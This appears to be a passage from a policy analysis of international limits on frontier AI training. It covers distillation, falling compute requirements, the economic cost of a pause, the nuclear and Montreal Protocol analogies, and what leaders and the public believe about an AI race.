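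Even when a company keeps a model's weights secret, a rival can buy the model's answers and use them to train a cheaper model. An early example of training on another model's answers, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. DistilBERT's developers had full access to the original model, whereas a rival usually sees only the text the model produces.

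American companies say Chinese developers distill their models on a large scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are accusations by competitors, and neither shows how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying.

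A distilled model mostly learns what its teacher demonstrates. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws, perhaps because American models refuse to show those skills to ordinary customers. Distillation makes it cheaper to catch up with the best existing model, but it cannot take a developer beyond that model the way a new method can.

Companies can make a model harder to copy by closing suspicious accounts, limiting what the model reveals or keeping it off the market. These measures have no close nuclear equivalent, since nobody could learn to build a bomb by buying electricity from a reactor. They also conflict with the companies' business of selling access to the model's answers.

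### Rediscovery

Developers can also work out a method for themselves once they know that it is possible. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. But in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, and only four months later DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open model of this type.

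The second case is an example of fast imitation, but it doesn't show how much DeepSeek discovered independently. Published research, staff who change jobs and distillation may all have contributed. An agreement could restrict publication or access, but researchers would still know that an approach had worked.

### Training gets cheaper every year

Whether a follower copies or rediscovers a model, training one of the same ability needs less compute each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the saving with a formula for how well a model predicts text:

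L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the prediction error, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that remains however large the model is, and the other letters are constants. The study treats better methods as if they multiplied N and D by fixed factors every year. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the product of those two factors shows how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same error. The study found that this requirement fell by a factor of about 3 a year.

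Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured performance on tests instead. They put many benchmarks on one scale and assumed that a model's score rises in proportion to the logarithm of its compute, plus an amount for the quality of its methods. Their main estimate is a factor of 6 a year. That estimate depends on how much compute alone raises the score, which they worked out from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families.

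In an invented example, better methods add four points a year. If ten times the compute adds five points, a year of better methods reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10^(4/5), or about 6. If ten times the compute adds only three points, the same improvement in methods reduces it by a factor of 10^(4/3), or about 22.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. It takes several scores on a combined index of ten benchmarks. For each score, it finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median estimate is a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold.

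| Estimate | What it covers | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Many benchmarks, without models known to be distilled | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Ten benchmarks, 2023–2025, including distilled models | 16 or 60 times | 2 to 200 around an overall guess of 20 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest covers only the first and largest stage of training, while MIRI's also includes later stages that teach a model to reason or use tools. MIRI counts distillation too, because it is estimating how quickly followers catch up rather than how quickly the leaders' methods improve.

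MIRI's method is also sensitive to unusual models. Its estimates of the yearly efficiency gain for single scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A commenter on MIRI's full post blamed wasteful models such as xAI's Grok 3, which make the next model look very efficient. When MIRI's researcher removed Grok 3 and another large model, the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted this and predicted a gain of about 13-fold over the following year.

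Epoch AI's data include a similar case. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the same as the example run. Less than seven months later, Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same but used roughly 86 times less compute. Kimi used only about 11 times less compute than OpenAI's GPT-5, and scored slightly lower. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

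*The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on some of the earlier estimates, guesses that the true rate is about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. Better training data may account for much of the progress. Some gains appear only in larger runs. In one set of experiments, modern models needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small runs, and 26 times less when the runs were 30 times larger.

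Other evidence supports lower figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and all three put the rate at a factor of about 3 or 4 a year. A rate below 3 therefore looks unlikely, but any single number used as the basis for a treaty is likely to be wrong.

### What this does to a compute limit

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls 100-fold in

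ln 100 ÷ ln r years

The table applies this to the example run, which needs 145,000 H100s for 100 days. The last column shows when training a model to the same ability would need only 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find.

| Saving per year | Time for a 100-fold fall | H100s needed after two years | Time until 10,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 16,000 | 29 months |
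| 6 times | 2.6 years | 4,000 | 18 months |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 570 | 12 months |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 40 | 8 months |

A fixed limit therefore weakens even if nobody breaks it. To hold AI ability steady, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year at the slowest rate in the table, and by more than nine-tenths at a rate of 16 times a year. Each cut would bring smaller data centres under inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also concludes that inspectors must either start with a broad system or keep expanding a narrower one.

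Cheaper hardware compounds the problem. According to the same paper, each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation as the year before. If better methods also cut the computation needed to a third each year, the $2.3 billion of chips in the example would cost about $150 million after two years. The paper also warns that AI systems could speed up research on efficiency, since much of it is ordinary programming and engineering.

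The fastest rates probably overstate how quickly a ceiling would fail, though. They come from followers reproducing abilities that a stronger model already has, often with that model's help. If everyone observed the ceiling, there would be no stronger model to learn from, and further progress would depend on new methods, for which the lower estimates are a better guide. A ceiling might slow this progress too, because developers could no longer run the large experiments needed to show that some methods work. No nuclear limit has needed such frequent revision, since 8 kilograms of plutonium is as useful to a bomb-maker today as when the IAEA adopted that figure.

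### Bomb designs without bomb material

Nuclear secrets have spread widely as well. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy, but the Soviet Union needed four more years to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved a year or two.

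In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company to Pakistan, and his private network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received drawings of a warhead, but gave up its programme in 2003 without having made material for a bomb. Iran bought centrifuge drawings in 1987 but did not begin enriching uranium at Natanz until 2006. Investigators also found electronic copies of warhead designs on computers in Switzerland, and could not tell who else had them.

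These cases support Afina and Lewis's view that material was the main obstacle. But Khan's most damaging exports gave his customers the means to make the material themselves. For AI, the equivalent would be chipmaking technology, which is harder to copy than weights. Someone who has copied a finished model needs only the compute to run it.

### Chips for running the copies

Running one copy of a frontier model may take only a few dozen chips, but using it on a national scale takes far more. Suppose 32 H100s can run a stolen model for 50 AI agents at once. A million agents would then need 640,000 H100s, nearly a third of all the AI chips in China. A government that wanted AI to do much of its research, intelligence or military planning would still need large data centres, however it got the weights.

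This limits states, but it limits criminals only weakly. A nuclear explosion requires a minimum amount of fissile material, whereas someone with half the chips can still run half as many agents, and 50 may be plenty for a cyberattack. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the older closed models they resembled. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

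The limit set by inference compute also weakens with time. Research that MIRI cites found that the price of a given level of performance on difficult tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models within a year. Controls on inference compute could therefore do part of what controls on fissile material do for nuclear weapons in an agreement about how large states use AI, but they could not keep a particular dangerous skill out of private hands for long.

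### Would followers slow down too?

Copying does the most damage to a ban on possessing models. To enforce one, governments would have to find every copy on every drive, and missing one could make the failure permanent. Copying does less to undermine a limit on training the next model, because a copy of today's model doesn't come with the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a better one at the frontier. The copy can still help with that training by writing data and assisting with research.

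If only American companies stopped, Chinese developers would probably reach their level in roughly four to eight months, judging by the measured lags. Chan observes that Chinese developers want to catch up. According to Mint's *AI race*, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, has suggested that they "may need to speed up their pace" to feel the risks that worry Americans, though he acknowledged the need for balance.

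Chinese developers would probably slow down after catching up, because they would have no newer American models to distil and no fresh demonstrations of what works, and they have less compute for finding out themselves. How much they would slow is uncertain. Open models have stayed a few months behind through three years of rapid progress. The followers' progress could depend on the leaders', or both could be advancing because of better chips and published research. Only a halt would show which explanation is right.

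American companies could also slow their followers without halting development, by keeping their best models off the market. That would cut off distillation, but the companies would lose sales and keep racing each other out of public view.

Under a joint halt, countries that complied could not overtake each other, but stealing a model would become more valuable. A stolen model is now out of date within months, while under a halt it would remain among the best for as long as the agreement lasted. Governments would therefore have to guard the last permitted models much more closely than companies guard their models today, and stop anyone from publishing their weights.

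## What restraint would cost in money

If companies had to stop building better AI models, they would lose far more in sales than they would spend guarding the last models they were allowed to build. Nuclear weapons earn nothing, so limiting them loses no sales. Governments pay to build and guard them, and save money by retiring them. Nuclear energy does have commercial value, but in the 1950s and 1960s governments found a way to restrict the weapons while still selling the energy.

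### The bargain over nuclear energy

President Eisenhower proposed the exchange in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. States would give an international body some of their fissile material for peaceful use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens this body to a bank. The IAEA never held material on that scale, but Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who writes on AI policy, traces the later nuclear laws and institutions to this speech. The United States, and soon the Soviet Union, supplied research reactors to dozens of countries, and American agreements required the buyers to accept inspections.

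Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. In return, Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards.

The bargain was possible because a power station doesn't need bomb-grade material. A country that imports fuel with 4 per cent uranium-235 loses no electricity by promising never to enrich uranium to 90 per cent. Nuclear power stations generate roughly 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, worth about $160 billion at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. The limits on weapons remove almost none of that.

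The same plants can still make both reactor fuel and uranium for bombs. Producing a kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium takes 193 SWU of enrichment work, about 143 of which go into reaching 4 per cent. A state that enriches its own reactor fuel has therefore already done about three-quarters of the enrichment work needed for bomb material. Governments still disagree about whether Article IV protects enrichment. Research reactors carried a similar risk. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

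AI has no equivalent of the gap between uranium enriched to about 4 per cent for reactors and about 90 per cent for weapons. The model that writes the best software for a bank may also be the best at breaking into one, so a limit on capability low enough to prevent the break-in would also leave the bank with worse software.

### The AI industry in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion between July and September 2026. Anthropic's results come from the prospectus for its November share sale, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. Quarterly figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports its revenue, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports its operating loss.

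| July to September 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss | Standing of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | Company filing, normally unaudited |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | Anonymous sources, unaudited |

The two companies have also counted revenue differently in the past, so their total is only approximate. Reports of OpenAI's annualized revenue vary even more. In late September, Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources in *Scoop*, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a lower figure, unchanged for two months. Multiplying OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by four gives only $40 billion.

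Anthropic's growth is better documented. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge. Anthropic had taken on debt that lenders could convert into shares, and the recorded value of that debt rose as the shares became more valuable.

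Investment is several times larger than these sales. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Not all of that is for AI.

AI is already common in business, especially among large companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September. Among American firms of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026).

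The gains in output are less clear. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit. Much of the value a limit would remove is therefore value people expect from AI in the future.

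### What a limit would leave on sale

Requiring companies to test models or report incidents would reduce their revenue very little. A joint cap on capabilities at the level of today's best models would reduce it more, but companies could still sell those models.

Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers switch to new models because better ones keep appearing. If no company could release a better model, they would have less reason to leave the one they had. The figure is therefore better evidence of what a company would lose by stopping alone than of what companies would lose by stopping together. Anthropic's prospectus also warns investors that its safety measures could slow it down against less cautious competitors.

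Even a joint ceiling would push prices down, because developers of open-weight models would catch up. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97 per cent since the end of 2024. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models' share of text traffic rose from 13 per cent in April to more than half in August, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. If prices fell further under a ceiling, AI developers would lose revenue but their customers would gain, so the economy would lose less than the developers would.

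The largest loss would be the revenue that investors expect from models nobody has built yet. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. That is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a price that makes sense only if sales keep growing for years.

Companies have also signed contracts that depend on that growth. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute. It can leave some of these contracts early. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that from 2027 Anthropic can end its deal with SpaceX with 90 days' notice, while a $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036. Yeni Şafak counts at least $417 billion that Anthropic must pay whatever happens to its business.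 Over ten years, that would average $42 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at its current pace. The full $895 billion would average $90 billion a year, which Anthropic could not pay without growth or new capital.

### Estimates of the cost of a pause

Guthmann wrote in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (September 2026) that he had not seen a great analysis of this question. He listed work that could continue if frontier training stopped, such as fine-tuning existing models, improving the software around them and reorganising companies to use them better. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how investment in compute leads to automation and growth, could help estimate the cost of a pause but does not provide that estimate.

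Bayesian Investor's *financial costs of an ai pause* (2026) estimates the effects of a hypothetical international agency enforcing drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028, cutting spending on training by 90 per cent and slowing AI progress fivefold. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would fall 27.8 per cent at once and still be down 17.6 per cent a year later. Frontier developers would lose 69 per cent of their value, chip companies 56 per cent and the largest cloud companies 34 per cent. AI revenue in 2028 would be $911 billion instead of $1.52 trillion. Since the forecast for 2027 is $930 billion, nearly all of that $604 billion loss would be forgone growth.

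The estimate's ranking of the losers is useful, but its totals are not reliable. It assumes that investors in 2028 would expect economic growth to reach 30 per cent a year by 2040, with AI revenue of about $200 trillion, more than the world produces today. The model also implies a loss of $840 trillion in the value of AI companies, over 11 times its assumed value for the entire S&P 500. Bayesian Investor calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary and shows that the immediate fall in the index ranges from 19 to 36 per cent, depending on how central AI is to growth and how much of its value requires new training runs.

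A smaller calculation needs fewer guesses. Let R be the present yearly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, about $108 billion at the third-quarter pace, and let G be the extra revenue they would earn next year without a limit. If a limit removes a share s of the growth and a share u of the existing revenue, they forgo

sG + uR

Suppose revenue would otherwise double, so that G is also $108 billion. For s under a joint ceiling, the table uses 25 and 80 per cent, which are Bayesian Investor's low and high values for the share of AI's near-term value that depends on new frontier training.

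| Limit lasting one year | Growth lost (s) | Existing revenue lost (u) | Revenue forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ceiling at today's best models | 25–80% | 0 | $27–86 billion |
| The same ceiling, with a price war | 25–80% | 20% | $49–108 billion |
| Withdrawal of models under six months old | 100% | 80% | $194 billion |
| Complete shutdown | 100% | 100% | $216 billion |

The third row is an upper bound, because many customers would go back to older models. If revenue would have tripled instead of doubling, the first row would be $54–173 billion. The table leaves out Google, the Chinese developers and everyone who earns money by using AI, so it shows only the order of magnitude of the cost to two companies.

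Suppliers could lose more than developers. If the four cloud companies halved their planned spending, builders and chipmakers would lose about $360 billion of orders in a year, equal to over 1 per cent of American output. Some of that money would go to other investments, though probably not immediately.

A long ban on stronger models could cost far more than any of these sums. *ai risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that AI able to replace human labour would raise growth rates at least tenfold, and compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880. If that is right, the cost rises every year the ban lasts, and figures based on present revenue are little help in estimating it.

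A short pause might cost less than its length suggests. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a developer's research capacity builds up as e^(γt) − 1, where γ is the growth rate of compute and t is time. A pause that starts at time z and lasts for δ forgoes

C = e^(γ(z + δ)) − e^(γz)

The developer then resumes with more compute than it had when it stopped. If compute doubles every nine months and the pause runs from month 12 to month 18, the developer reaches the capacity it would have had at month 18 about four months late, and the capacity it would have had at month 36 only about one month late.

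This works only if companies keep buying chips that they are not allowed to use for training. The paper also cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that such a stock of unused compute could lead to a burst of very fast progress when an agreement ends. The pause that costs companies the least may therefore be the most dangerous to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the more governments expect to gain from AI, the more important it is to judge accurately when they can safely relax an agreement.

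The economist Charles Jones compares such costs with the danger by putting a dollar value on the risk of death. American regulators generally value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of output per head (Stanford GSB, 2026). The top of the range for a joint ceiling, $86 billion, is about $250 for each American. By Jones's reasoning, the ceiling would be worth that much if it lowered everyone's risk of dying by 1 in 40,000. Delay could also lead to deaths if stronger models would have found medical treatments sooner, and the calculation should include those deaths.

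### How the money turns into resistance

Even a limit whose benefits to society exceed its cost can fail, because those who would lose money know it and can organise against the limit. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. But the industry is divided, and in early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

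Governments want the growth too. NIPP, an American think tank on defence policy, describes the United States as publicly committed to winning an economic and technological race. In 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded a rule on exports of advanced chips two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled innovation. The United States later decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China. According to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), the White House hopes this will keep buyers of American chips using American software. China's government wants AI agents and similar products to reach 90 per cent adoption by 2030.

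Ordinary savers increasingly share the AI industry's financial interest in growth. Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and the company set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). *we need a hardware moratorium now* cites second-hand figures showing that seven technology companies made up 34 per cent of the S&P 500 in early 2026, so anyone whose pension tracks the index has a stake in them. Weapons laboratories and arms manufacturers lobbied for nuclear arsenals, but no comparable group of savers ever depended on the arsenals' growth.

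The companies also depend on each other. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, rent it computers and resell its models. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a disappointment could simultaneously bring down share prices, make debts harder to repay and wipe out promised revenue. A sudden ceiling might have the same effect, which is a reason to announce one early and tighten it in steps.

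Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so they can outvote the other shareholders. As a public benefit corporation, the company also has a legal duty to weigh the public interest against profit. When it listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised not to bend to business pressure over safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But the founders' voting control does not protect the company from its creditors. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed, so slower growth could put it at risk of default.

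The resistance to a ceiling would weaken if investors lost faith in AI, because a ceiling costs them less when they no longer expect the growth it would prevent. The S&P 500 fell 2 per cent on the day Anthropic listed, its sixth daily loss in a row, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* describes growing doubt that the industry's investments will pay off soon. But a slump could also make governments more protective of the companies that survive it.

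### Why firms might accept a limit

A limit that binds every rival can save a company money. OpenAI's reported figures imply that it spent nearly $21 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion. If a joint ceiling let it halve its costs without losing customers, it would almost break even. American cigarette makers saved money this way after Congress banned their television and radio ads from 1971, because many of those ads had only moved smokers between brands.

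AI training is different because it also improves the product, and companies would not gain equally from restraint. A ceiling at today's best level would let followers catch up, so it would suit them better than it would suit the leaders. A limit on the pace of progress would keep the leaders ahead, so the followers might refuse to sign.

### Sharing the benefits

Several proposals would apply the energy bargain to AI. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", first published in Lawfare, the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate to stop dangerous AI from spreading. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes such sharing as a way to attract countries that are not at the frontier, and cites research suggesting that it could also appeal to those that are, because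 they would gain customers. China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization also includes technology sharing.

AI is in some ways easier to share than nuclear fuel. An essay published by LawAI, a research institute on AI law, points out that one person's use of a model does not stop anyone else from using it, and suggests that the United States share its best models even with China. The chips that run the model are still scarce, so access on a national scale would be expensive. The supplier can cut off a country that breaks the agreement, much as a fuel supplier can stop deliveries, but only if it runs the model on its own servers instead of handing over the weights.

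Benefit sharing gives third countries a stronger reason to stay out of the race than it gives the United States and China to slow down, a limit these proposals tend not to mention. The NPT offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that had no nuclear weapons and agreed not to acquire them. A ceiling on frontier AI would require the most restraint from the United States and China, which already have the best models and so could not be compensated with better ones.

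### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known case of a profitable industry accepting a global limit is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation for years but backed an international limit in 1986. It expected to sell substitutes, and a worldwide rule would stop competitors from undercutting those with CFCs. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

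The Montreal Protocol shows that an industry can quickly drop its opposition to a limit once the limit applies to everyone, but the other conditions for agreement were unusually favourable. CFCs brought in only around 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, while Anthropic earns substantially all of its revenue from AI. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cost to the country at about $21 billion and the benefits at more than $3 trillion, so the United States had good reason to act even if others did not. CFCs gave no country a military advantage, and cheating was detectable because the gases collect in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

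Substitutes mattered most in the case of the Montreal Protocol, because a refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold. A customer who wants a more capable AI model cannot get the same thing from a less capable one. A ceiling on AI would come closest to the Montreal case if the permitted models, with better software around them, could do most of the work that customers would have paid to have the forbidden models do.

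## What leaders and experts believe about winning and shared danger

A government will refuse even a limit that costs its companies little if it expects the winner of an AI race to dominate everyone else, but it may accept an expensive one if it expects stronger models to endanger their own makers. In one of RAND's models, states decide whether to speed up by weighing the perceived benefit of moving first against the perceived risks. Nobody can observe leaders' beliefs directly, so the evidence consists of polls, games, leaders' statements and, most usefully, decisions that required them to give something up.

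### What Washington and Beijing say and do

The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and described the goal as global dominance. President Trump has since said that "whoever wins AI wins" (War on the Rocks, 2026). China's government decided in 2017 that the country should lead the world in AI by 2030, and in its latest five-year plan it calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development".

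Neither government explains what winning would allow it to do. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that AI development has no clear endpoint, unlike building a bomb or landing on the moon, and that the country that uses AI best will benefit most. The official statements are compatible with that view. They show that both governments want to lead, but not that either believes the leader could overpower everyone else.

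Governments' decisions about chips are better evidence of what they believe than their slogans are. The United States licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, a good chip, to China, its main rival. It would probably not do so if it expected AI to settle the contest within a few years. Chinese regulators banned purchases of the weaker H20, although a country that was behind and expected the same would want the chips. Both decisions have other explanations, including Nvidia's lobbying and China's fear of backdoors, but they fit badly with a belief that a decisive advantage is close.

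Trump and his officials now call AI in general "superintelligence", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains, so their use of the word doesn't show that they expect machines far beyond human ability.

### Surveys of experts and the public

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. About 35 per cent said a slower pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38 per cent said a faster one, and the rest chose the current pace. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and being skilled at building models does not make someone a skilled forecaster.

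People with good forecasting records were less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median "superforecaster" gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates. Both surveys predate today's models, and neither included a question about whether one country could use AI to dominate the rest.

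American voters prefer caution, but less firmly when a question says that slowing down could mean falling behind. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured careful development, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Respondents to a September 2026 Politico poll were split on slowing down and perhaps falling behind, even though 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

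More Americans prioritize keeping AI under human control than competing with China. In an Associated Press-NORC poll published in October, about 8 in 10 American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters in another October study opposed companies building superintelligence at all.

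Polls of this sort measure American opinion fairly well, though few respondents have had to think about a treaty. Chinese opinion seems very different. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people in China online, so its sample is more urban and educated than the population as a whole. Public opinion may also matter less in China, because the government doesn't have to win elections.

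### War games

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams, usually four, play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. Its organizers had run 43 games over four years when they published their conclusions in 2024. Teams playing technology companies generally started racing, and told governments that safety mattered while neglecting it internally. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. Players also hoarded chips and researchers. When something disrupted the chip supply, AI progress slowed but didn't stop, and relations became less stable.

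These conclusions rest on the facilitators' experience of a game about an AI race, so the races that broke out are not surprising. It is more informative that losing governments used force, because players could have negotiated or tried to catch up instead.

*Refining MAIM*, a MIRI essay that represents its author's views and not the institute's, describes two other tabletop exercises. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects continued more slowly, and the author never saw espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halt AI development. The author calls this a limited sample.

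RAND's exercises are closer to actual policymaking. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants work through an AI crisis for the United States with a simulated National Security Advisor. These sessions can reveal what advice a president might get, but not what Beijing would do.

Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a US–China crisis game over Taiwan between August 2023 and November 2024, with players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities. In *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas asked them how best to use a new AI tool as tensions rose. The players were well suited to the task, but the game was about using AI in a crisis, not whether to build a stronger model.

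Games are most useful for finding moves that planners have overlooked. They are poor evidence of how often leaders would make those moves, because the players don't risk losing a city or an election.

### Could the winner dominate?

The argument for a decisive advantage usually starts with AI that does AI research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its models become able to improve AI ten times as fast as human researchers can. By the time the follower reaches that point, the leader has made progress that would have taken human researchers five years. If the follower then speeds up just as much, it stays that far behind. With such a lead, a country might invent weapons its rival cannot counter, or software that disables the rival's nuclear forces.

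This is an invented example, and each step could fail. Followers can copy much of what the leader does, and open models have stayed only months behind. Research also requires running experiments on chips, so ten times as many automated researchers would not produce ten times the progress unless they had much more compute.

Using a new ability also takes time. Armies have to buy equipment, retrain people and test tactics, and factories need time to produce a weapon after software designs it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares the contest to an event with several disciplines, in which a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later.

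For at least the next few years, nuclear deterrence is the most important obstacle to the winner of an AI race dictating to a nuclear-armed rival. The winner would have to disable almost all of the rival's weapons at once. If the rival had 600 warheads, roughly China's total in 2025, a 99 per cent effective attack would leave six. The winner could not rehearse the attack on the real targets, so its leaders would be risking their own cities on a prediction that it would work. Better sensors might eventually find hidden missiles and submarines, but the rival can build more of both.

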